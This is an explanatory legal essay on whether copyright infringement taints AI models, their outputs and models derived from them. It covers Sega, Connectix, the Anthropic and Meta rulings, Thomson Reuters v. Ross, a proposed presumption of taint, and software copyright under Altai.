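The game publisher Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence, because Sega's terms would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of Accolade's games. *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (Reinhardt, 1992) describes two stages in Accolade's work.

Accolade first bought a console and three Sega cartridges. A cartridge holds object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs but people cannot practically read. Accolade's engineers wired a decompiler into the console to make that code readable, printed it out and looked for what the three games had in common. They loaded the code back into a computer, changed it and watched what happened. Then they wrote a manual describing what a game needed to run on the Genesis. According to the employees who wrote it, the manual described only functions and contained none of Sega's code.

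In the second stage, Accolade wrote its own games from the manual. It later added 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code to the manual and the games, because a new version of the console would not run a game without it. The games were between 500,000 and 1.5 million bytes long.

The trial judge barred Accolade from selling any Genesis game it had created, wholly or partly, by means that included disassembly. The order in effect treated the games as fruit of the poisonous tree, because it covered them based on how Accolade had made them.

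On appeal, Accolade argued that intermediate copying infringes only if the end product is substantially similar to the original. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the statute gives owners the right to reproduce their work and makes no exception for copies used only internally. The printouts and computer files could therefore infringe regardless of what the finished games contained.

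Accolade won on fair use instead. It was a commercial competitor, but it had copied the code to study the requirements for compatibility, which copyright doesn't protect. It had already developed most of the games for other machines. Copying whole programs counted only slightly against it because its final use of them was so limited. On market harm, Reinhardt thought a sports fan might well buy both *Mike Ditka Power Football* and Sega's *Joe Montana Football*. He held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them. The court lifted the injunction but left Sega free to claim that the finished games infringed.

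*Sega* helps AI developers less than it appears to. Accolade had to copy the protected code to learn the ideas in it, whereas anyone can learn the ideas in a novel by reading it. Developers also want the expression, because they want models that write well. Since Accolade's copying was fair use, the court did not have to decide whether unlawful copying taints a product that copies nothing.

### Connectix and the downloaded BIOS

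That problem came up eight years later, mostly in a footnote. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, software that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. It had to imitate both the PlayStation's hardware and its BIOS, the built-in program that operates the console.

In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp* (Canby, 2000), Connectix's engineers bought a PlayStation, extracted the BIOS from a chip and ran it on their computers alongside their imitation of the hardware, watching the signals that passed between the two. When this didn't explain a fault, they disassembled parts of the BIOS. They then wrote their own BIOS. Sony did not claim that the finished product contained any Sony code, but the trial judge banned sales because Connectix had gone beyond studying the BIOS and had used it to develop its own software.

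The Ninth Circuit reversed. Canby found that the distinction between studying code and using it was artificial. Sony also argued that many of the copies were unnecessary, since the engineers could have disassembled the whole BIOS at the start and worked from that. Canby replied that under *Sega* the method must be necessary, but the number of times the engineers use it does not matter. Most of the copies were made when the engineers switched on their computers, so under Sony's rule Connectix could have improved its legal position by leaving them on overnight.

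But Connectix had also used another copy of the BIOS, which an engineer downloaded in full from the internet early in the project. The team began its reverse engineering with that file and dropped it when it found this was the Japanese-language version. Sony said the download was itself an infringement that justified the ban. Canby did not decide whether the download infringed. He wrote that even if it did, damages would compensate Sony, and a ban would deprive the public of a product that "itself infringes no copyright".

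This case is the closest of the older cases to a model trained on pirated books. The court assumed that the initial copy was unlawful and that the final product copied nothing, and it allowed sales to continue. However, Judge Canby limited the ruling to the record, in which the download had played "a minimal role, if any". A court could distinguish the case of a developer whose model depended on pirated books from beginning to end.

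In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), another appeals court was stricter about how a copy was obtained. Atari's lawyers had got Nintendo's source code from the Copyright Office by falsely saying that they needed it for litigation. According to *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering*, the court held that Atari's intermediate copying would have been fair use but was tainted to the extent that it relied on the illicit source code. The taint affected only the fair-use defence for that copying. Atari's finished program was a separate problem because it was probably substantially similar to Nintendo's.

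### Where clean material does suffer

A few rules in copyright law more closely resemble the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine. Section 103(a) of the Copyright Act denies copyright to any part of a new work that uses someone else's copyrighted material unlawfully. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), Timothy Anderson had written an outline for a fourth *Rocky* film without permission. When the studio released its own *Rocky IV*, he sued, claiming it took his story. The judge held that Anderson's outline infringed because Rocky and the other established characters appeared throughout it, and that he therefore had no copyright even in the plot he had invented.

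Lemley counts this as fruit of the poisonous tree and dislikes it. Anderson's additions belong to the public in theory, but only the owner of *Rocky* can use them in practice, because anyone else would infringe the films. The same would be true of additions in an unlicensed sequel about Orrin, the pharmacist in the imaginary novel, whether or not the writer used a model. But section 103(a) applies only where the new work uses the old one's expression. It also denies the new author copyright and does not by itself make anyone liable.

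An injunction can also block material that doesn't infringe. Lemley's example is *Woods v. Universal City Studios* (1996), in which a judge halted the film *12 Monkeys* during its release because one scene depicted the plaintiff's copyrighted chair, even though the rest of the film didn't infringe.

The most drastic remedy a court could order against a language model is destruction. Section 503 lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the plates, masters and other articles that could be used to reproduce them. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporates its work. If a model's weights contain memorized news stories, the weights might count as an infringing copy or as an article for making one. Even then, a judge could choose a milder remedy. Destroying the model would prevent further outputs, including clean ones,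 but would not make its earlier clean outputs infringing.

### Pirated books and the models trained on them

In June 2025, two judges in the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled two days apart on models trained on pirated books. In the first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) recounts that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books it knew had been pirated. Anthropic later spent many millions of dollars on print books, which its contractors cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away. It put all the books into a central library that it meant to keep "forever", and copied selected ones to train the models behind its Claude chatbot.

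Alsup examined each use separately. He held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". In discussing its purpose, he did not distinguish between pirated and purchased books. Scanning the print books was fair because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. The pirated library was not fair use, and all four factors weighed against it, according to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

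Anthropic had argued that the library was just a step towards training, so the fair purpose of training should excuse the piracy. Alsup disagreed, partly because Anthropic had kept books that it had decided never to train on. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that he distinguished *Sega* and *Connectix* because the defendants there had bought their copies. (Connectix's engineers had also downloaded a copy, but the fair-use ruling covered only the BIOS from the console they bought.) ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Alsup went further, calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the copier trains on the books at once and then discards them. He added that he did not need to decide the case on that basis.

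The piracy made Anthropic liable for the library, but not for the models or their outputs. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users any infringing text, and Alsup accepted that filtering software prevented it. He assumed that the models had memorized the books, but still held that the training was fair use. He wrote that the authors could bring a different case if infringing outputs ever appeared.

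Under the criminal rule, police who obtained evidence unlawfully might be allowed to use it if they could show that they would have found it lawfully anyway. Anthropic eventually bought and scanned every one of the books in dispute, but as Mukherjee and Chang read the ruling, these purchases did not cure the earlier piracy. Copyright law is therefore stricter than criminal procedure about the original wrong, although it is more lenient about what results from it.

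Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about the downloads. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2025), thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had considered spending up to $100 million on licences, but gave up and took the books from pirate collections known as shadow libraries. The plaintiffs argued that nobody can claim fair use without starting from an authorized copy. Chhabria thought this was circular, because the fair-use test is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He also thought the *Atari* court had misread the earlier cases it relied on. He held that the downloads were transformative because Meta made them to train Llama, and the training was highly transformative.

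On Chhabria's approach, a lawful final purpose can justify the initial copying, while Alsup requires the developer to justify each step separately. Neither approach makes the later use unlawful merely because the initial copying was. Chhabria said the source of the copies could matter if, for example, Meta's downloads had helped keep the shadow libraries running, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of that.

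Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims before any trial over the pirated library. The settlement sets no precedent on whether a remedy for piracy can extend to a model.

### Should the law reach further?

Congress or a higher court could extend liability beyond what courts have imposed so far. Lemley proposes three considerations for deciding when liability should cover a product that doesn't infringe: whether the defendant infringed deliberately, how hard the infringement is to detect, and how much value the defendant added.

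Anthropic's piracy was deliberate. According to Alsup, the company could have bought books from many places, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". The case for deterrence is strongest against people who choose to infringe, because a harsher remedy may lead them to negotiate a licence instead.

Training is also hard to detect because it happens out of sight. Alsup complained that even in the lawsuit, Anthropic resisted disclosing on the record which copies it had used, and took back a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training data. Lemley accepts this difficulty of detection as a reason for stronger remedies. He is wary of the related argument that owners should get more because the ordinary remedy pays too little once they have caught someone. Writers with registered books need that argument less than most owners do,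 since they can claim statutory damages for each work.

The third consideration points the other way, and I would expect it to decide most cases.

A model can translate a letter or find a fault in a program, which no book in its training set can do, and any one novel contributes very little to the model. Lemley would limit liability in every field where the defendant has added substantial value, and he warns against blocking useful drugs and computer programs because of how they were made.

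The case for treating an individual output as tainted is weaker still. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story about a lighthouse keeper has pirated nothing and usually cannot find out what the developer did. Making that person liable would do little to deter the people who download the books. Mukherjee and Chang aim their proposed presumption of taint at developers for much the same reason.

### Market dilution

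Outputs that copy nothing can still count against a developer under the market-dilution argument. This argument concerns the fourth fair-use factor, which Chhabria regards as the most important. News publishers may also need the argument.

Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey* starts from the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve people's incentive to create. A developer copies thousands of biographies to train a model, which can then produce an endless supply of new ones. These can take readers from existing biographies without sharing a sentence with them. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep selling, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not, and fewer people would then bother to write one. Chhabria expected the effect to vary by type of book. He thought romance and spy novels looked more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read for who wrote them.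 He worried most about unknown writers. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes him suggesting that a flood of generated books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

The argument runs in the opposite direction from the poisonous tree. It uses lawful outputs as evidence that the copying behind them was unfair.

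Alsup had considered the same harm and dismissed it, comparing it to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them.

*Sega* is a more serious obstacle. Reinhardt distinguished a use that takes over the market for the original from one that merely lets the copier sell works of the same type, and Accolade's new games fell into the second group. A generated spy novel that copies no earlier one seems to belong there too. Chhabria's point about scale may answer this, since Accolade released a handful of games and a model can produce any number of books. But that makes dilution a matter of degree, and a court would need evidence of how many readers the originals lost. Opponents also object in principle that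 copyright was never meant to protect authors from competition by works that copy nothing.

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had no such evidence. They relied mainly on two other theories of harm, which Chhabria called "clear losers". One was that Llama could reproduce their books, although neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. The other was that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing their books as training data, but Chhabria held that they had no right to that market. Because they barely mentioned dilution, he ruled for Meta, but he predicted that authors with better evidence of market effects would often win.

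Other courts need not follow Chhabria. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the ruling treats this "indirect substitution" as only potentially a recognised harm, and Law360's *IP Notebook* calls the theory unsettled. Chhabria did not expect the theory to shut models down even if it prevailed. He thought developers who lost on fair use would usually have to pay for a licence, and that a court would stop them only if they could not or would not pay.

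## Does taint pass to models and data built from earlier outputs?

A training set may include material that a contractor wrote from someone else's copyrighted text or that another model generated. The original author is then two or three steps away from the finished product. The closest case American courts have decided concerns a search engine for lawyers.

### The memos behind Ross's search engine

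Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal-research service, displays short summaries called headnotes above the court opinions it publishes. Each headnote states a point of law and links to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence was founded to build a rival that lawyers could question in plain language. Ross asked for a licence to train its software on Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

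Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its software on them to recognise which passages answer which questions.

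The finished product searched about ten million public-domain court opinions and returned excerpts from them. It did not generate text or show users any headnotes.

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, largely denied summary judgment in 2023 because the parties disputed the facts, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* explains. In February 2025, he granted most of Thomson Reuters's motion and admitted that he had reached the right view late (Bibas, 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*).

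To decide whether the contractors had copied, Bibas compared three texts: the headnote, the memo question and the court opinion behind both. A headnote and a question might resemble each other only because both followed the judge's wording, so he needed the opinion to rule that out. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose memo questions closely resembled them but differed significantly from the opinions. For 2,243 of these, Bibas concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. He did not need Ross's search results to reach that conclusion.

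### Were the headnotes original?

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, affirmed on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The appeal came before any trial and covered only fair use and the originality of the headnotes. Ross no longer disputed that the contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did.

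Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the court's opinions to be copyrighted. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the court's language and to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, but the editors still had to choose which point of law to state, which facts to include and how to phrase them. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court held these choices showed the minimal "creative spark" that copyright requires. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), by the commentator Markus Brinsa, adds that the judges left open whether a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word would qualify, though none of the 2,243 headnotes did this.

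Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the only way of expressing an idea. For example, if a court holds that a landlord must give thirty days' notice before an eviction, there are few ways to say so accurately in one sentence, and whoever owns such a sentence comes close to owning a statement of the law. If the headnotes had merged with the law they stated, Ross would have copied nothing protected and needed no fair-use defence. But all 2,243 headnotes differed from the opinions they summarised, so there were at least two ways to state each point, which weakens the objection. Two is still not many, though, and the objection is stronger for the plainest headnotes than for the rest.

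### Did clean outputs excuse the copying?

Ross asked the appeals court whether fair use protected its internal use of the headnotes to train a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Ross wanted the non-infringing outputs to justify the copying done to train the search engine.

The court did not accept that. It conceded that using headnotes to train software was "arguably" slightly different from showing them to lawyers. But Ross used the headnotes to build a platform that helps people find the law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function on them. The judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative" at best.

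Ross relied on *Sega* and *Connectix*, where engineers had copied game code to reach the functions inside it. Ross had told Judge Bibas that the headnotes also stayed behind the scenes, where software turned them into "numerical data", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Breaking court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI*. Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, quotes Bibas's answer that the earlier cases involved computer code and depended partly on the need to copy it to reach the underlying ideas, and that neither was true of headnotes. At oral argument in June 2026, Judge Bove pointed out that Ross already had the judicial opinions and chose not to use them, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability in Ross*. The final opinion states that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not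 a justification for copying."

The appeals court also distinguished *Google Books*, in which Google scanned whole libraries to build a search tool. That tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross meant to replace Westlaw. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that Bibas barely explained why Ross's copying differed from the copying courts excused in *Google Books* and similar cases. Sag thought Bibas came closest when he observed that Ross's method of retrieving opinions closely paralleled Westlaw's. The appeals court explained the difference more fully, but it too relied heavily on the competition between the two products.

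Brinsa reports that, among the remaining fair-use factors, the factual character of the headnotes counted slightly in Ross's favour. The amount taken did not, although Bibas had thought it did. Ross had used a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but each was a complete work, and Ross could have managed without them. Market harm also counted against Ross, because it had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices and some law firms had switched.

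Ross's employees had also tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials and by posing as ordinary customers. The judges said this weighed against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use, but they did not decide whether it does.

Ross's liability therefore rested on copying protected headnotes while it developed the product, and the court did not hold that any search result infringed. If LegalEase had written its questions from the free court opinions, Ross could have sold the same kind of search engine to the same law firms without infringing Westlaw's headnotes. Ross's competition with Westlaw mattered only in deciding whether fair use excused the copying.

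### How far the ruling reaches

Both courts distinguished Ross's software from generative AI. Bibas noted that only non-generative AI was before him. Montgomery-Reeves explained that the software created no new expression and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

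The Copyright Alliance (2025), which had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, reads the result broadly. Its commentator Kevin Madigan (2026) defends the claim in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. That view has some merit, because a developer can no longer assume, at least in the Third Circuit, that training is transformative just because nobody sees the training data. A company that trains a news chatbot on newspapers and sells it to people who would otherwise read them looks a lot like Ross.

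The reasoning in the Ross case is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because most of the model's uses differ greatly from the purpose of any novel in its training data. Ross also had a free source that would have served the same purpose, and a chatbot developer may not have one. The two California judges who considered such models in 2025 both thought training was highly transformative, and a Third Circuit decision doesn't bind courts in California or New York.

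### When one model trains on another's text

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. These outputs are a kind of synthetic data, meaning data generated by a machine instead of a person. Suppose a company pirates the novel about the village pharmacist and trains a model on it. A second company uses that model to generate a few million short texts and trains its own model on them, without ever having a copy of the novel.

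*Ross* is a reasonable guide to how existing law would treat this. If the first model reproduced the pharmacist's opening chapter and the second company copied it into its training data, the second company copied the novelist's expression. It would need a defence, such as fair use, even if it did not know where the chapter came from. But if the texts were thank-you notes, chemistry lessons and stories about lighthouse keepers, the company reproduced nothing of the novelist's and would need no defence. The same would be true of a third model trained on the second one's text.

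Distance from the original makes infringement harder to prove. The novelist would have to show that the book was in the first model's training data, that its expression survived in the generated text, and that this text reached the second company. Mukherjee and Chang think this burden will become impossible to meet over several generations of models. They call the chain of models an "AI Ouroboros" and warn of "copyright laundering", in which developers filter out obvious copies at each stage until nobody can trace what remains. In *Ross*, by contrast, the court could trace the headnotes into the training data.

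Models trained carelessly on their own outputs get worse, an effect known as model collapse. But developers can combine generated text with feedback from people or other models, so a long chain of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs, is technically realistic.

Mukherjee and Chang find each of the existing legal tools inadequate. Striking similarity will seldom appear, because developers train models to avoid close matches. A looser comparison of "total concept and feel" would catch coincidental resemblances when a model has learned from much of the internet. Contributory liability requires direct infringement by someone else, and users may be generating text that infringes nothing. Courts can generally penalise a company for destroying evidence only if the company had a duty to keep it. The public summary of training data that European law requires would show an author what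 went into one model, but not what passed from that model into the next.

The laundering metaphor assumes that protected expression survives filtering as money survives laundering, which is part of what the paper needs to prove. If filtering removes a novelist's expression completely, only facts, ideas and style remain, and anyone could have used those in the first place. The proposal makes most sense where some protected expression has survived but nobody can find it. This is a real possibility, since the paper cites experiments in which researchers extracted training text even from commercial models that developers had trained to behave well.

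### The proposed presumption

Under the proposal, a court must first hold that a developer trained a model by copying works without permission, and that neither fair use nor any other defence excuses the copying. An accusation isn't enough and, as the test is worded, neither is a settlement. The proposal cites the trial ruling in *Ross* as a clear example. *Bartz v. Anthropic* fits less neatly. According to the proposal, a model can fail the test because its developer kept pirated books in a permanent library, but Judge Alsup condemned the library and held that the training itself was fair use.

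The owner must then show that the model now in dispute is "principally derived" from the infringing one. The authors define this as material dependence, which a court would judge by both quantity and importance. They give several signs of it:

- The developer started from the infringing model's weights, merged them into another model, or used the infringing model as the "teacher" in distillation.
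- A material portion of the new model's training data consists of the infringing model's output.
- Part of a modular system, such as one of the specialised sub-networks in a "mixture of experts", depends on the infringing model. The taint may then cover only that part.

A developer who takes a lawfully trained model and adjusts it on its own licensed documents would ordinarily fall outside the test.

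If the owner shows both things, the court presumes taint and the developer must answer with evidence. Mukherjee and Chang would go further and make the developer prove its case on the balance of probabilities, because it controls the records. The developer could show a clean lineage, using dataset inventories, licences and a history of the model's saved versions. Or it could show that it had purged the taint, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by "unlearning", a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a finished model. Independent auditors would have to test any purge under a plan registered in advance. Statistical tests for whether a model trained on a given text could support the case but not decide it, because their error rates are a known problem.

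If the developer failed, a court might disable the affected component, or keep the model off the market for as long as lawful development would have taken. It could also award damages, profits or a continuing royalty. It would order the model destroyed only as a last resort, for wilful and continuing infringement or taint that nobody can remove. To protect trade secrets, the developer would first give its records only to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. A neutral expert would examine the model only if the records didn't settle the matter.

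### A model trained 60% on another model's text

Suppose a court has ruled, in a final judgment, that company A infringed copyright by training a model on a million pirated novels. Company B trains a smaller model on 100 billion tokens, 60 billion from A's model and 40 billion from newspapers that B licensed.

Existing law gives some novelists a possible claim. If one token in 10,000 of A's text belonged to a passage that closely repeated a novel, B's training data would contain six million such tokens, or about sixty novels' worth at 100,000 tokens a book. The copyright owners could sue B over its copies if the passages were substantial enough and the owners could find them, though B could plead fair use. Novelists whose expression never appeared in A's text would have no claim against B.

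Under the proposal, all of this text could count against B. Mukherjee and Chang set no percentage, but 60% is almost certainly a material portion. A much smaller share might be enough too. If B had taken only 2% of its data from A, but that 2% taught its model to follow instructions, a court could find that a core capability of the model came from A. It is less clear what a court should do if B's model would have worked nearly as well without the 60%.

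B can't prove a clean lineage, because its own records show where the text came from. More filtering won't help, since the authors reject "scrubbing" as superficial. They compare it to the small changes Jeff Koons made when he copied a photograph as a sculpture, which left the photograph recognisable. Unlearning is also difficult, because B's records identify only A's text, not which novels to remove, so B might have to remove the influence of all 60 billion tokens. The safest course would be to retrain on the newspapers and find a replacement for the rest.

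Suppose B can't afford that, and a court turns to its profits of $10 million. Under the Copyright Act, B must prove which part of the profits did not come from the infringement. If the court attributed 60% to A's text and divided that $6 million equally among the million novels, each novel's share would be $6. The proposal does not explain how to divide the money when no book has a visible connection with the model.

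The taint would also last longer than the dependence that justified it. If company C trained a model 60% on B's text, and every later company did the same with its predecessor's, A's share of the ancestry would fall to 36% for C and below 8% by the fifth model in the line, counting B's as the first. But the presumption would apply in full to every model, because each would still depend mainly on a tainted one. Mukherjee and Chang compare their purging route to the attenuation exception in criminal procedure, but they don't treat distance alone as enough to remove the taint.

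### Objections and replies

The proposal would make a model's commercial use actionable even without proof that its outputs resemble a protected work. Mukherjee and Chang reply that they are changing only the burden of proof, and that the presumption applies only after a court has found infringement upstream. They also say they are not proposing strict liability for outputs.

That reply doesn't quite work. A presumption normally helps a party prove something the law already requires, such as copying in fact, but taint is not an element of copyright infringement. If the court instead presumed that B's model contained protected expression, B could respond by proving that it didn't. Under the proposed presumption of taint, B can't respond that way and must prove where the model came from or show that it has purged the model.

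The paper's comparison with patent law has the same weakness. When a patent covers a manufacturing process, a court can sometimes require the maker of a product to prove that it used a different one. But Congress has also made it an infringement to sell products of a patented process, and copyright owners have no equivalent right over everything that someone makes with an unlawful copy. The paper also cites DVDs pressed from a bootleg master, but each of those DVDs contains the film.

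A related objection is that attaching liability to everything B's model learns from A's could restrict material that copyright leaves free, because much of it may be grammar, facts and genre conventions. Mukherjee and Chang answer that their rule protects neither ideas nor style, since anyone may still learn the same things from a lawful source. This answer is fair but incomplete. B would still be liable for where it learned an unprotected idea, which is closer to trade secret law than to copyright.

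They also say the rule would not displace fair use, because a court would still consider that defence when it judged the first model's training. They accept, however, that a valuable new use later in the chain could not excuse the original infringement. Otherwise, they argue, one transformative product at the end of the chain could excuse any number of illegal steps before it.

Small developers have a more practical complaint, which is that a large company can keep detailed records and afford to train a model twice, while a start-up may be able to do neither. Mukherjee and Chang reply that developers could often repair one component instead of rebuilding everything, and that standard certificates for clean data would lower the cost. They think today's uncertainty, with lawsuits large enough to destroy a company, may deter small firms more than a strict but clear rule would. They also cite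 music, where licensed streaming grew after the courts stopped free file-sharing on Napster.

Certificates would help a start-up choose its data, but a start-up that builds on a popular model this year still couldn't know whether a judge will rule against that model's training three years later. The authors would let courts consider the start-up's reliance on the model when choosing a remedy, so it might escape an injunction, but it would find out only at the end of a lawsuit.

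No known decision adopts the presumption, and the authors concede that copyright law has generally had no such rule. Getty Images, Ziff Davis and the New York Times have all asked courts to destroy models, which the authors see as a sign that plaintiffs already think in terms of lineage. They believe judges could adopt the rule under their existing powers, as courts have adapted copyright to earlier technologies. Legislation seems the more natural route, given how far the rule departs from the usual elements of infringement.

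The appeal ruling makes *Ross* a stronger authority for the first step of the proposal than it was when the paper appeared in January 2026. But *Ross* is an odd example of a poisonous tree, because Ross's search engine returned only passages from public court opinions. Someone who trained a new model on its results would be copying text that nobody owns, yet under the proposal they might still have to prove that the new model is clean.

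## When does generated code infringe?

Copyright law classes a computer program as a literary work. A generated program can therefore infringe by repeating an earlier program's text or by copying its structure, much as a detailed plot summary can infringe the copyright in a novel. But judges protect much less of a program than of a novel, because most of what a programmer writes is there to make a machine do something.

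### Why software gets less protection than fiction

In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court considered a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included ruled ledger forms for using it. The Court held that the copyright covered the explanation but not the system. The copyright didn't cover the forms either, because nobody could use the system without forms much like them.

Walker (1992) extended this reasoning to software in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, an opinion for the Second Circuit. He wrote that a program has more in common with a recipe for scrambled eggs than with the story of Humpty Dumpty's fall. Both the recipe and the story are writing, but people follow the recipe to get something done.

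Another appeals court had given software owners broader protection. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a dispute over a program for running a dental laboratory, the Third Circuit treated the program's overall purpose as its one idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Because such a program can be organised in many ways, this approach protected almost all of its design. Walker rejected the approach because a program consists of many smaller programs, each with its own idea.

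Computer Associates warned that companies would stop investing in program design if they could not count on broad protection. Walker thought the company had a point but replied that copyright does not reward hard work for its own sake. He expected his test to narrow the protection of software.

### The three steps in *Altai*

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, let the scheduler run on different operating systems by translating its requests. A programmer named Claude Arney left for a competitor, Altai, and took ADAPTER's source code (its human-readable form) with him. He used it to write a similar component called OSCAR, and about 30% of OSCAR 3.4 came from ADAPTER. Altai accepted liability for that version and an award of $364,444.

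The appeal concerned OSCAR 3.5, in which programmers new to the project had replaced the copied code. Almost none of its lines matched ADAPTER's, but Computer Associates said the program still had ADAPTER's structure. Walker agreed that copyright can protect a program's structure, because otherwise a plagiarist could escape liability by rewording each line. He set out the test now known as abstraction-filtration-comparison to decide how much of the structure copyright protects.

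In the abstraction step, the court takes apart the program that the defendant allegedly copied, retracing the designer's work in reverse. It starts with the code, moves up to the modules (the parts that each handle one task) and the information they exchange, and ends with the program's overall purpose. The trial judge in *Altai* used five levels: object code, source code, parameter lists (the information that goes into and out of a module), the services the program needs from the operating system, and a general outline.

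The court then filters out whatever copyright does not protect at each level, including elements dictated by efficiency. There may in theory be a hundred ways to write a routine, but if only one or two run well, the expression merges with the idea. Walker added that programmers all look for efficient designs, so two working separately may well arrive at the same one, which makes the resemblance poor evidence of copying.

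Other elements are excluded because something outside the program dictates them, such as the hardware, other programs it must work with, or the needs of the industry that will use it. Walker also included widely accepted programming practices, which cover the standard idioms that programmers learn from textbooks. These elements are the software version of *scènes à faire*, the stock material of a genre.

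Material in the public domain is also excluded. Open-source code is usually not in the public domain, even though anyone can download it, because its authors keep their copyright and license the code on conditions.

Walker called what remains the "golden nugget". In the comparison step, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of it and how important the copied part is to the owner's program as a whole.

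Walker insisted that judges filter the owner's program, not the defendant's. A court that started from the defendant's program might overlook the copying of a small but vital part of the owner's. For the same reason, a user can't excuse copying a routine by having a model surround it with thousands of lines of new code.

The trial judge had filtered OSCAR 3.5 instead of ADAPTER, but Walker thought this did not change the result, because the judge had found effectively nothing in OSCAR 3.5 that copyright could protect. The operating system dictated the list of services, and the organisation charts were too simple and obvious to protect. A few parameter lists and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) did resemble protected ones, but they contributed too little to the program to make it infringing. Altai therefore won on copyright, but the court sent the trade-secret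 claim back to the trial judge, because a program with none of ADAPTER's expression could still contain secrets that Arney had brought with him.

Ordinary readers make the final comparison for prose. But most jurors can't read source code, so Walker let trial judges decide how far to rely on experts. According to Digital Law Online, the experts have trouble too, because the test's language is unfamiliar to the computer scientists who have to apply it.

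### A worked example

Suppose a programmer writes software that helps pharmacies telephone patients who are about to run out of tablets. This is part of it, in the programming language Python:

```python
# The forgetful first, the proud last.
QUEUES = ["forgetful", "anxious", "busy", "proud"]

def days_left(tablets, per_day):
    return tablets // per_day

def call_list(patients):
    due = [p for p in patients
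           if days_left(p.tablets, p.per_day) < 7]
    due.sort(key=lambda p: p.surname)
    return [(q, p) for q in QUEUES for p in due if p.temper == q]
```

The code finds every patient with less than a week's supply, sorts them by surname and puts them into four queues by temperament. In the full program, twelve modules handle the calls. Each queue has its own script, and patients who don't answer change queues according to unusual rules. For example, a busy patient moves to the anxious queue, while a proud patient waits two days and then moves to the forgetful queue.

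| Element | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Calling patients before their tablets run out | No | This is the program's purpose, which is an idea. |
| The `days_left` calculation | No | There is hardly any other efficient way to write it. |
| The fields in each patient's record | No | The program has to read records in a format that the national prescription service sets. |
| Selecting items from a list and then sorting them | No | Programmers do this everywhere. |
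| A calendar of public holidays | No | The programmer took the code from the public domain. |
| The wording of the telephone scripts | Yes | The programmer chose the words freely. |
| The twelve modules, what they exchange and the route between queues | Probably | Many other arrangements would work as well, and nothing outside the program required this one. |

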